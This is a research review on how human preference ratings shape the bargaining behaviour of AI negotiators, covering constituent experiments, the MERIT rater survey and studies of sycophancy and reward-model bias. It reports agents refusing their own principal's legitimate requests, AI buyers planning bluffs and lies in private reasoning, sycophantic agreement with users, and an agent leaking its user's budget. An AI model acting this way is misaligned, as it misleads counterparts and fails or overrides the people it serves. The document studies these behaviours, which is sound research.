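Hawkish constituents might also help a negotiator by limiting what the negotiator can accept. Humphreys describes a well-known conjecture that a negotiator in international talks can credibly turn down a poor offer by pointing out that hawks at home would never ratify it. That probably doesn't explain the hawks' advantage here, since neither representative knew about the other's constituents. Raters wouldn't give a tuned model this advantage either, because they can't block the sale of a camera, although the camera's owner can.

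### Demands, limits and accountability

A tough opening demand may be only a show. The third experiment therefore also asked for the lowest offer a representative would accept. It told 284 people in the UK to imagine that they were lawyers negotiating a patent licence fee of between $500,000 and $2.5 million. The other side opened at $750,000. Converted from the experiment's nine-step scale into dollars, the average answers were:

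| Constituents | Counteroffer | Lowest acceptable fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doves | $1.63 million | $1.19 million |
| Hawks | $1.97 million | $1.46 million |

Hawkish clients raised the lawyers' real limits as well as their opening demands. Mentioning that a successful deal could lead to future business lowered both. But in the two chat experiments, telling representatives they would negotiate with the same person again had no detectable effect.

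The fourth experiment, with 319 people, used the same dispute to test accountability. Some participants were told that their clients would fill in a satisfaction survey and that pleasing them would help the firm's reputation. Others were told that pleasing the clients mattered little, and a third group was told nothing about whether it mattered. Participants told that it mattered little would accept a fee about $115,000 lower than those told nothing, and this reduction was similar for hawkish and dovish clients. Those who expected a survey were no tougher than those told nothing, which suggests that people feel answerable to clients by default. The evidence is weak, though, because the overall effect was borderline and counteroffers did not change.

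Constituents can also react after an offer has been made, which is closer to what raters do. Aaldering and colleagues describe an experiment in which representatives divided points between their own group and another, then received happy or angry feedback that the researchers had invented. Representatives who generally cared about others were generous to the other group in the first round. They kept treating the two groups alike after happy feedback but favoured their own after angry feedback. The feedback did not affect representatives who mainly cared about themselves. *Parochial and universal cooperation in intergroup conflicts* (2014), the thesis that contains this work, concludes that approval of a cooperative first offer makes representatives more cooperative.

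The angry constituents didn't say why they were angry, and the generous representatives assumed that they themselves had been too generous. A rater who picks the firm camera reply doesn't give a reason either, and may have picked it only because the other reply was too long. A reward model learns from many more choices than the representatives had, so it can separate the effect of length from that of firmness if enough comparisons vary one without the other.

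### Dishonest tactics

Constituents affect negotiators' honesty as well as their toughness. In an online experiment with 173 people, those negotiating for a team were more willing to use tactics such as false promises than those negotiating for themselves (3.54 versus 3.03 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, 109 students could send ready-made messages during a negotiation, some labelled as misrepresentations or false promises. Students whose constituents mostly tolerated lying sent an average of 3.87 dishonest messages, compared with 1.76 for those whose constituents mostly insisted on honesty.

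Among 171 students, willingness to deceive rose linearly as the number of constituents who tolerated lying increased from none to four, so a tolerant minority had no more influence than its size would suggest. The disproportionate influence of hawks therefore doesn't extend to every constituent who urges a representative to go further.

Hawkish constituents may still encourage dishonesty without mentioning it. In two more experiments, with 167 and 322 participants, representatives were about as willing to deceive when their constituents only urged competition as when their constituents openly tolerated lying. Both groups were more willing to deceive than representatives whose constituents insisted on honesty. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so some of the difference is probably because insisting on honesty made representatives more honest. If the effect carried over to models, ratings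 that favoured firmness could also make a model more willing to lie, for example by inventing a rival buyer.

### Whether hawkish raters would have extra weight

In the holiday experiments, the sellers read several messages and gave the hawkish ones extra weight. A reward model has no such built-in tendency, because the standard way of fitting it counts every choice equally. Suppose three doves and a hawk each compare the two camera replies once, and the doves pick the conciliatory reply while the hawk picks the firm one. The firm reply wins a quarter of the comparisons. Under the idealised tuning formula with β = 0.1, a model that began by giving both replies equally often would then give the firm one about once in 59,000 times. A human seller hearing from the same four people might have let the hawk set the strategy.

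The experiments on representatives therefore give little reason, by themselves, to expect ratings to make models tough. The way a developer collects the data could still give hawkish raters extra weight.

The simplest way for a minority of hawks to prevail is to supply more of the comparisons. In the group of four, the hawk would outvote the three doves by rating more than three times as many pairs as each of them. Hawks could also be a small minority of all raters but a majority of those who rate negotiations. This could easily happen where people choose their own topics, since someone who enjoys haggling is probably more likely to ask for help with it. A reward model scores each answer in the context of its prompt, so it could learn from these people to favour firmness in bargaining and from everyone else to favour courtesy in other conversations.

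A minority can also prevail by being more consistent. Suppose a quarter of raters are hawks who pick the firm reply 95% of the time. The rest are mild doves who often choose for other reasons, such as clarity, and pick the firm reply 40% of the time. The firm reply then wins about 54% of comparisons, and the same tuning would raise its frequency from 50% to about 82%. If a developer also gave more weight to strongly held preferences, a few passionate hawks could have more influence still.

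Hawkish pressure may also reach a model through the people who write the instructions for raters. They answer to managers and customers, much as a union official answers to members, and they have to decide which complaints to act on. If they take complaints that the model gave in too easily more seriously than complaints that it was too stubborn, their instructions could favour firmness even if most raters are doves. None of the experiments tested this.

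Finally, a model could act as the representative. Three owners of a camera might tell it to be reasonable while a fourth tells it not to budge. Language models learn from human writing, so a model might give the fourth owner extra weight even if no rater had rewarded it for that. Researchers could test this by giving a model the messages from the holiday experiments and measuring its concessions before and after preference tuning.

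## What raters preferred when they compared AI bargaining transcripts

Experiments on voters and representatives are only indirect evidence of how raters would judge an AI negotiator. The most direct evidence comes from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, which proposed the outcome score for buyers described earlier. The researchers showed people pairs of negotiations between language models, asked which was better, and set the score's weights to fit their answers. We can learn a good deal from the results about which bargains raters want, but much less about whether they like a tough manner.

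### How the survey worked

The negotiations came from AgoraBench, a test environment the researchers built, in which one model plays a buyer and another plays a seller in nine kinds of market. The survey covered nine products, including cameras, drones and wine. For each product, 20 workers on Mechanical Turk (180 workers in all) compared 20 pairs of dialogues. In the first ten pairs, both buyers got the product they set out to buy, at different prices. In the other ten, the buyers ended up with different products, so workers had to weigh a lower price against, say, a less suitable camera.

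Workers answered three questions about each pair: which negotiation was more favourable, which was closer to a real purchasing decision, and which strategy seemed better. In all three, they were told to take the buyer's perspective. The strategy question was the closest to a question about negotiating manner, but even its wording included price and cheaper alternatives as things to consider.

The researchers paid $1.45 per survey, which they expected to take ten minutes. It took 26 minutes on average, so workers earned about $3.33 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage. Such low pay could have encouraged careless answers, although workers averaged 78 seconds per pair, which is slow for someone clicking at random.

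To screen out careless workers, the researchers used the first question in each of the first ten pairs, which they thought had an obvious answer. They kept only workers who gave that answer at least seven times. Someone guessing would pass about 17% of the time, so the check is useful but lets some careless workers through.

The check may also have affected the result. Those ten pairs were the ones in which both buyers got the same product, so the obvious answer was presumably the cheaper deal. If so, the check would have removed attentive workers who often preferred the more expensive deal because they liked how the buyer behaved, and their answers would best show whether a buyer's manner affects preferences.

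*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports identical weights but mentions only twenty participants, probably meaning twenty per product. Because the weights did not change, the dialogues must come from models available by 2025. Current models may bargain in ways that raters would judge differently.

### What the choices rewarded

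The score combines three quantities. Consumer surplus measures how much of the possible gain the buyer kept:

consumer surplus = (buyer's maximum − price paid) / (buyer's maximum − seller's cost)

Negotiation power measures how far the price fell from where the seller started:

negotiation power = (asking price − price paid) / (asking price − seller's cost)

The acquisition ratio measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted. A language model converts each product into a list of numbers, and the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The wanted product scores 1. In the study's camera market, where the buyer wants a DSLR, an ordinary digital camera scores 0.78 and a film camera 0.57.

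The researchers fitted the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, using differences between the two dialogues in each pair, and got:

score = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Suppose a model is now bargaining for the buyer of the $900 camera. The buyer would pay at most $850, and the camera cost the seller $600. The seller also has a simpler camera with an asking price of $700, which cost $500 and has a similarity of 0.78 to the one the buyer wants. Here are two possible deals:

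| | Wanted camera for $760 | Simpler camera for $650 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer surplus | 90/250 = 0.36 | 200/350 = 0.57 |
| Negotiation power | 140/300 = 0.47 | 50/200 = 0.25 |
| Acquisition ratio | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Score | 1.88 | 1.66 |

The simpler camera leaves the buyer $200 under budget, compared with $90 for the wanted camera, so it scores higher on profit alone. The wanted camera has the higher MERIT score, and would at any price up to about $791.

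The full score predicted workers' choices better than profit alone, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80 compared with 0.68. Given one case in which a worker picked the first dialogue and another in which a worker picked the second, the AUC is the chance that the score leans further towards the first dialogue in the former case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers appear to have tested the score on the same choices they used to fit it, which usually overstates a model's accuracy, but the effect should be small because the score has only three weights.

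This improvement in prediction seems to reflect mostly a preference for getting the right product over getting a bargain on the wrong one, and probably has little to do with how the buyers bargained. When both buyers get the same product, their acquisition ratios are equal and the other two quantities rise as the price falls, so the score always ranks the cheaper deal higher, as profit does. The two measures can rank deals differently only when the products differ.

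The published weights can't show how strong any of these preferences were, because the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 3. This preserves their relative sizes but discards the information needed to calculate a choice probability. The two deals in the table differ by 0.22 points. If the original weights also added up to 3, about 55% of raters would choose the wanted camera. If they added up to 30, about 90% would. These percentages would have very different effects in the tuning formula, so the published weights aren't enough to predict how far preference tuning would move a model.

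### A better price or a tougher manner

In one sample pair from the survey, the buyer who asked politely paid less, which shows why the raters' choices are hard to interpret. Both buyers want a DSLR with an asking price of $550. The first offers $450, says $500 is the limit, and pays $500, and the seller remarks that the buyer drives a hard bargain. The second opens at $400, politely asks for $450, and gets it. With the study's buyer budget of $500 and seller's cost of $400, the first deal scores 1.40 and the second 2.20.

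A worker who picked the $450 deal might have liked the price, the low opening offer, the courtesy or the shorter conversation. The buyer who got the better price made the tougher opening offer, but the other buyer was firmer about a limit. The researchers didn't vary price and manner separately, so the choice can't show which of these the worker liked.

The "negotiation power" score is calculated only from prices, so it doesn't measure forcefulness, despite what its name could suggest. A buyer who threatens to leave gets the same score as one who asks nicely if both pay the same amount for the same camera.

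The score also doesn't measure consistency, which mattered a lot to voters. In one AgoraBench negotiation, a buyer played by the small model GPT-4o mini offered $480 for a camera, then $475, then $450, and then $480 again, which the seller accepted. The researchers describe these reversals as unnatural and say they weaken a buyer's position. The buyer's score is the same as if it had offered $480 every time.

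Raters may still have cared about manner. An AUC of 0.80 leaves many choices unexplained, and some of those could reflect a liking for politeness or firmness. Researchers could check with little extra work by counting the threats, final offers and courteous phrases in each dialogue and adding those counts as predictors alongside price. A positive weight on threats would suggest that raters like them even when they don't improve the deal. An experiment would give stronger evidence, since buyers who threaten probably differ in other ways too.

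Workers in this survey read whole negotiations with the price stated at the end, so they could reward results directly. In training, raters who see only a single reply might instead reward replies that sound likely to get a good price, even if what they strongly prefer is the good price itself.

### How the score treats walking away

Every failed negotiation receives a score of zero, following a common convention in economics. This rule has a large effect on which bargaining style scores best, but it isn't based on the judgments of the raters, who seem to have compared only completed deals.

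Suppose the camera buyer can pay the full $850 now or hold out for $760 and risk losing the camera. Paying $850 brings no profit but scores 1.25, mostly because the buyer gets the right product. Buying it for $760 scores 1.88. A buyer who cared only about profit would hold out given any chance of success, but one trying to maximize the score would do so only if the chance were above about 67%.

One example comes from the study's tests of buyers that followed a fixed schedule, starting at half their budget and raising the offer in equal steps. When GPT-5.1 bargained this way for single products, it reached a deal in only 50% of attempts, compared with nearly 100% when it chose its own offers. Its average profit per attempt was slightly higher on the schedule ($25.10 against $22.50, counting failures as zero), but its score was lower (1.42 against 1.85). Training on the score would therefore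 discourage a stubborn style that training on profit might encourage.

### Training on the dialogues people preferred

The researchers also used the preferred dialogues to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, rather than preference tuning. The trained model then played the buyer against DeepSeek-v3.2, a seller absent from its training dialogues. The table compares it with the same model before fine-tuning and with a version whose prompt contained the MERIT formula.

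| Buyer | Single product: score | Single product: deals | Several products: score | Several products: deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| With the formula in its prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred dialogues | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning raised both the score and the deal rate considerably when there were several products to buy, but made almost no difference when there was only one.

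Most of that second improvement came from reaching more deals. The approximate score per completed deal (the average score divided by the deal rate) rose only from 1.51 to 1.57. Had it stayed at 1.51, the higher deal rate alone would have lifted the average score to about 1.41, accounting for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. In these markets, learning from the preferred dialogues seems to have helped the buyer reach agreement more often without accepting worse deals.

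It's unclear how much of this was due to the workers' preferences. The dialogues came from GPT and Gemini models, and a small model might improve by imitating larger ones regardless of which dialogues people liked. The researchers would have needed to train another copy on the rejected dialogues to find out.

Putting the formula in the prompt made stronger models bargain harder on price. In single-product negotiations, the average price GPT-5.1 paid fell from $279 to $270, and the average price Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid fell from $295 to $282. Both still reached a deal at least 99% of the time. One would expect both results, because the prompt told the models to push the price as low as possible while avoiding a failed deal.

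Some of that bargaining involved bluffing. One buyer that had the formula wrote in its private reasoning, "I need to make them think I might walk away." Buyers without the formula planned similar hints, so the formula did not introduce the tactic.

All the dialogues that workers judged came from markets that allowed deception. The buyer's instructions said it could be "deceptive or cunning", and the seller's were similar. In the sample pair, workers saw what the negotiators said to each other but not their private reasoning, so workers could not have known whether a buyer who claimed to have only $500 was lying. But fine-tuning used the buyer's private reasoning as well as its words, and the model may therefore have learned to plan lies that workers did not know they were approving.

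Allowing deception generally helped the buyer, raising its score by 0.10 and the deal rate by about 11 percentage points on average across the models tested. The researchers warn that training models to succeed under these rules could teach them to lie. The results cover only scores, prices and deal rates, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned model became less honest.

### Whose side the rater takes

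The instruction to judge from the buyer's perspective largely determined whether raters would favor a lower or higher price. When two buyers get the same camera for $450 and $500, the cheaper deal is better for the buyer and worse for the seller. If the survey had asked about the seller's perspective, most workers would presumably have picked the other dialogue. The choices therefore can't show whether raters like tough negotiators in general. They may show only that people can tell which deal is better for the side they were asked to take.

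Other experiments suggest that people often prefer a softer negotiator when they are the ones negotiating against it. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), people played suppliers negotiating with a chatbot that bought on behalf of a company. The participants were business students in two of the experiments and professional negotiators in the third. A competitive chatbot obtained bigger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. They may have preferred it partly because they gave up less money.

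People may judge an agent differently when it works for them. In *Negotiation with the help of a negotiation agent*, Penchev (2023) gave 30 people, nearly all of them young and working or studying in technical fields, an AI assistant for a negotiation over dividing the tasks of making a pizza. Fifteen had an assistant that conceded gradually, and the other 15 had one that barely conceded. Participants trusted the unyielding assistant more (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence because the groups were small, and the unyielding assistant also suggested offers that were better for the user.

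Raters who take neither side might use other standards. For *PRISMA* (2026), a system designed to negotiate with emotional intelligence, three annotators scored each training dialogue on seven qualities, including emotional intelligence, fairness and whether the strategy was appropriate. The researchers kept a dialogue only if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on every quality. A buyer who got the camera for $620 by insulting the seller might do well under AgoraBench's instructions but fail this test.

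### Studies that hold the deal fixed

No published study of AI negotiators appears to have shown raters negotiations that end in the same deal but differ in threats, concessions or tone. Researchers would need that comparison to separate a preference for toughness from a preference for the resulting deal.

Telling a model to sound angry would not isolate the effect of tone, because the instruction also changes the result. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), AI buyers told to be angry drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers got smaller concessions and the most deals. The same problem arises in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), where agreeableness in simulated low-stakes negotiations improved most of the ratings a language model gave but moderately reduced the points earned. People who negotiated with an AI also rated it better when it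 was warmer, but the study didn't hold the outcome constant.

The nearest equivalent study involves human negotiators. *People prefer to negotiate with women* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) reused 100 online chats in which pairs of people had divided up camping supplies. In one experiment, 773 people each read five chats, imagined being one of the two negotiators, and rated the other. Readers who were told nothing about gender liked their partner more, and were keener to negotiate with them again, when the partner was a woman. Telling other readers at random that the partner was a man or a woman had no detectable effect, so the preference probably came from what the negotiators wrote.

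The original negotiators had also liked women more, even after the researchers adjusted for the points each side earned. To find out why, they used AI-assisted software to sort the messages into types such as questions, offers and rejections. Women accepted offers more often, and this was the only difference in behaviour that still helped to explain the gap in liking after further statistical adjustments. It accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap. Women and men earned about the same number of points on average, so accepting more offers did not seem to lower women's scores.

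This is some evidence that people like a conciliatory counterpart for reasons beyond the price. But the outcomes were equal only on average, not within each pair of chats, and nobody randomly assigned negotiators to accept more offers. The readers also imagined being the other party in the negotiation. They might well have been less pleased if someone negotiating for them had accepted offers as readily.

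## What raters reward in ordinary conversations

Most preference data doesn't involve bargaining, so its effect on how a model negotiates depends on raters' general tastes, such as a preference for confident answers or answers that take the user's side.

### Reasons, stories and rudeness

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tastes in 7,960 English-language conversations that 1,394 people from 74 countries had with 21 language models. The conversations come from PRISM, the collection of ratings that the PRISM-X study later followed up. Participants used a 100-point slider to score two to four replies to their opening message, then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The researchers used Google's Perspective API, an automatic text classifier, to estimate how likely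 each reply was to show certain traits.

The table shows the effect of raising that estimate by 10 percentage points for one trait while the others stay the same.

| Trait of the reply | Odds of getting the top score | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and nuance | +10.9% | +12.9% |
| Toxicity | +7.6% | −6.4% |
| Curiosity | +3.3% | −1.6% |
| Personal stories | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Compassion | No clear effect | +1.8% |
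| Respect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Affinity (a shared outlook) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These percentages are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The paper's figures for reasoning are larger (18% and 24%) because the researchers divided the effect of a 100-point rise by ten, which exaggerates gains and understates losses.

The strongest preference, for well-reasoned answers, favours neither toughness nor conciliation in the camera sale, because a seller can give a good reason for refusing $820 or for accepting it. It fits the finding that one sentence of explanation could make voters approve of a retreat. Participants cared about reasoning almost twice as much when they had chosen a controversial topic as when they talked about anything they liked. In the controversial conversations, they also gave slightly lower scores to replies that showed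 respect, which the classifier defines as including deference. If people also dislike deference in bargaining, they would give lower scores to a seller who begins, "I see why you'd try $700."

Toxic replies scored lower on average but were more likely to rank first. This can happen when raters disagree strongly about a rude reply. Suppose three raters give a rude reply 60, 60 and 5, and each gives a polite one 55. The rude reply wins two of the three comparisons, but it averages 42 and the polite one averages 55. A developer who trained the model only on winning replies would then make it ruder. The evidence for this is limited because the estimate is imprecise and the effect on top scores was clear only in controversial conversations, where the classifier may have mislabeled blunt discussion of an ugly topic as rude.

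Participants differed in several of these preferences. Those who wanted AI to reflect their own values cared less about reasoning and more about curiosity than others did. White participants cared more about reasoning, and people under 45 penalized toxicity more. Views of compassion, respect and affinity varied little between groups. People who wrote toxic messages rated toxic replies higher than others did, and they also tended to receive more toxic replies. An angry seller might therefore be more likely to get a harsh draft and to approve of it.

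### Confident wording

Other researchers have studied confidence, which isn't one of Perspective's traits. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and "cautious, defensive and uncertain" in others. Separate groups of paid workers rated 1,500 outputs for quality, errors and assertiveness, and the researchers checked some of them for errors themselves.

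The cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings. Across all outputs, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, though good answers may strike people as more assertive. Workers also missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs written without instructions about tone, but the workers thought the cautious ones had more.

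Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was tuned on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were equally good. This is only weak evidence that tuning on ratings makes models more assertive, because the models differed in many other ways.

Reward models, like raters, seem to favour confident answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research in which reward models gave otherwise identical answers higher scores when they expressed more confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions of knowledge and reasoning, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong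 one fell by 22.6% on average.

The evidence for a bias against hedging is therefore fairly good, but its effect on bargaining has to be inferred. Confidence is different from toughness, because a seller can concede confidently. A rater who dislikes hedging would prefer "It goes to someone else tonight" to "I might have to consider other buyers", and would also prefer "$820 and it's yours" to "I could maybe do $820". Tuning might make both threats and concessions more direct without changing how often the model makes either. Directness could still affect the price, since a buyer who hears "maybe" has a reason to ask for more.

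### Agreement with the user

If raters prefer agreement, their ratings could make a model more conciliatory. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred when the others were equal. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also favored an authoritative, assertive tone, which sometimes mattered more.

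A six-point shift would turn an even split into 56% to 44%. The idealised tuning formula would widen that to about 92% to 8% at β = 0.1.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how far replies agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They studied HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, collected to study how their values differ.

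| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winner agreed less | More agreeable reply's share of wins, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data provide little support for the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter.

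A dispute over a price seldom has a correct answer, so the closest category in the data is probably contested claims about morals or relationships. In that category, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment. Raters also favoured agreement more when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. A seller who has just called the buyer's offer an insult might seem unwilling in the same way.

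Fein and colleagues found that reward models are also biased towards agreeing with users. They took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could reduce the models' bias against hedging by removing a single pattern from their internal activity, with no loss of general accuracy. The same method couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement. A developer who corrected only the bias against hedging would therefore leave the bias towards agreement in place, with less to offset it.

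Whether preference tuning makes models agreeable is less clear. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models after each stage of training. The models were already highly sycophantic before preference tuning. Tuning raised their scores in only four of nine comparisons, where the average increase was 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was close to zero.

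One reason may be that some of the models had little room to become more agreeable. SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinions 92% of the time before preference tuning. Shapira and colleagues show that a given difference in reward changes a model's behaviour less when the model already behaves the same way nearly every time.

In the test most like haggling, the model first gave a correct answer. A simulated user then objected, sometimes with invented justifications or citations. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

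| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference tuning | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference tuning made two of the three models less likely to back down, which is a reason to doubt that it always teaches models to give in under pressure. But a model that holds firm on a medical question might still lower a price, since a price has no correct value.

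### Whom the model pleases

In an ordinary chat, the person who writes to the model is also the person it is supposed to help, and often the one who rates its answer. Data from such chats therefore can't show whether a model has learned to please the person it works for or whoever sent the last message, who in a negotiation may be the other party.

An agreeable model that helps the camera's owner write a reply will probably take the owner's side, even if the owner wants a fight. But if the model writes to the buyer directly, the buyer's messages may appear where a user's messages normally do, and a model that has learned to please whoever is writing might accept $700.

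Experiments outside bargaining support the first prediction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for a model's tendency to side with the user in a conflict, whichever side the user is on. Researchers test for it by describing the same conflict to the model from each side and checking whether it absolves the user both times. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, models adopted their client's account of a dispute and sometimes invented support for it.

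A model that takes the user's side can make the user less conciliatory too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked with an AI model about a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less agreeable one. A seller advised by a sycophantic model might well refuse a reasonable offer, though none of these studies measured offers or prices.

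Some indirect evidence supports the second prediction, that models please the other side. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a candid answer to a seller's question about price can help the seller and hurt the buyer whom the agent represents. In their tests, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. This failed to protect the user, but the cause could as easily be a habit of answering questions fully as a tendency to please. Revealing a budget also isn't conceding, although it makes good terms harder to get.

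Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe an agent selling a car that accepts $11,500 as soon as the buyer threatens to walk away. They attribute such concessions to the training that produces sycophancy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests the same cause may explain why agents concede too early. Both explanations are inferences, because neither paper compared a model's concessions before and after preference tuning.

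Li and Shi's own results suggest that many agents fail by refusing too much, which may make them useless to the seller but isn't an attempt to please the buyer. The researchers tested 13 models on tasks in which the agent had to serve its principal while talking to someone with other interests. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one fell in between. The three with the highest failure rates nearly always failed because they refused legitimate requests.

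Models can also lose track of whom they are serving. When Li and Shi told an agent to treat the other party as an untrustworthy stranger, it refused its own principal's requests in 9 of 12 test runs. Labeling each message with who the agent was talking to cut the refusals to 3 of 12.

Information about the person a model represents could also tilt it towards them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An agent selling a camera will normally have the owner's instructions in its prompt, which might have a similar effect. In these tests, however, the person described in the profile had also written the question. Researchers could separate the effect of the profile from the effect of who wrote the message by putting the owner's profile before a message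 from the buyer and seeing whose side the model takes.

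## How models bargain before and after different kinds of training

Raters' preferences affect bargaining only if training on them changes how a model negotiates. A direct test would be to tune a copy of a base model on ratings and have both models haggle over the same item. Researchers have so far run only parts of this test. Some have compared base models with tuned ones, but on how well they predict people's behavior. Others have observed tuned models bargaining, or trained them further on the outcomes of their negotiations, without comparing them with a base model.

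### Predicting human bargainers

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The models read records of games that people had played and predicted the players' next choices, 10,050 in all. In these games, people divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller's claims, or played ten rounds of a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

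At each choice, the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to "accept" and to "reject" as the next word, without having it write any messages. If a buyer had just offered $820 for the camera and the model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its prediction would be a 60% chance that the seller accepts (0.54 out of a combined 0.90). In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated more closely with what people did counted as better.

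| Choices to predict | Base model better | Tuned model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing money | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated simple games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot simple games | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than tuned models in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, but tuned models did better by about 4 to 1 on games people played only once. Within the longer haggling games, tuned models were slightly ahead in the first round (39 pairs to 33), and base models were ahead from the second round on (56 to 1). Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage, because they still did better by 5 to 1 when both models received identical plain text. Prompting the models to imagine a selfish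 or emotional player hardly changed the result.

The researchers argue that tuning shifts a model towards behaviour people approve of and away from how people actually behave. After several rounds with each other, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Raters seldom endorse this behaviour, so tuning makes it less likely, which is consistent with the idealised tuning formula. The tuned models' success in one-shot games is evidence that tuning didn't simply damage them.

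This explanation combines two ideas of approved behaviour. In the one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call cooperative. Tuned models may have done well in these games because they were better at producing textbook answers, a possibility the researchers also raise.

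The results also don't show whether tuned models overestimate or underestimate how tough people are. A constant error doesn't change a correlation, so a model that overestimated every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would score the same as one that got them all right.

Predicting a bluff is different from bluffing. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart make this distinction, noting that a model that played perfectly would be a poor guide to how people play. A tuned model could drive a hard bargain without foreseeing that an insulted buyer will walk away, or it could foresee this and give in.

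### Settling too soon

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. In the study, 216 Americans played in groups of three, and groups of language models then played from the same starting positions. Every player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps and could not discuss them. For comparison, the researchers wrote a Bayesian program that inferred the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused.

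In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o achieved 62% of the greatest possible total gain and groups of people achieved 59%. Groups of the Bayesian program achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. Many of the language models' proposals would have left the proposer worse off. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave, and other players often refused.

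This generosity doesn't lower the total gain, because every dollar one copy of GPT-4o gives away goes to another copy. GPT-4o would lose that money if it bargained against people or the Bayesian program, but the researchers never mixed the groups. Some of the generosity may also have been bad arithmetic. Accepting $700 for a $900 camera is conciliatory if the seller wants a quick sale, but not if the seller misread the offer.

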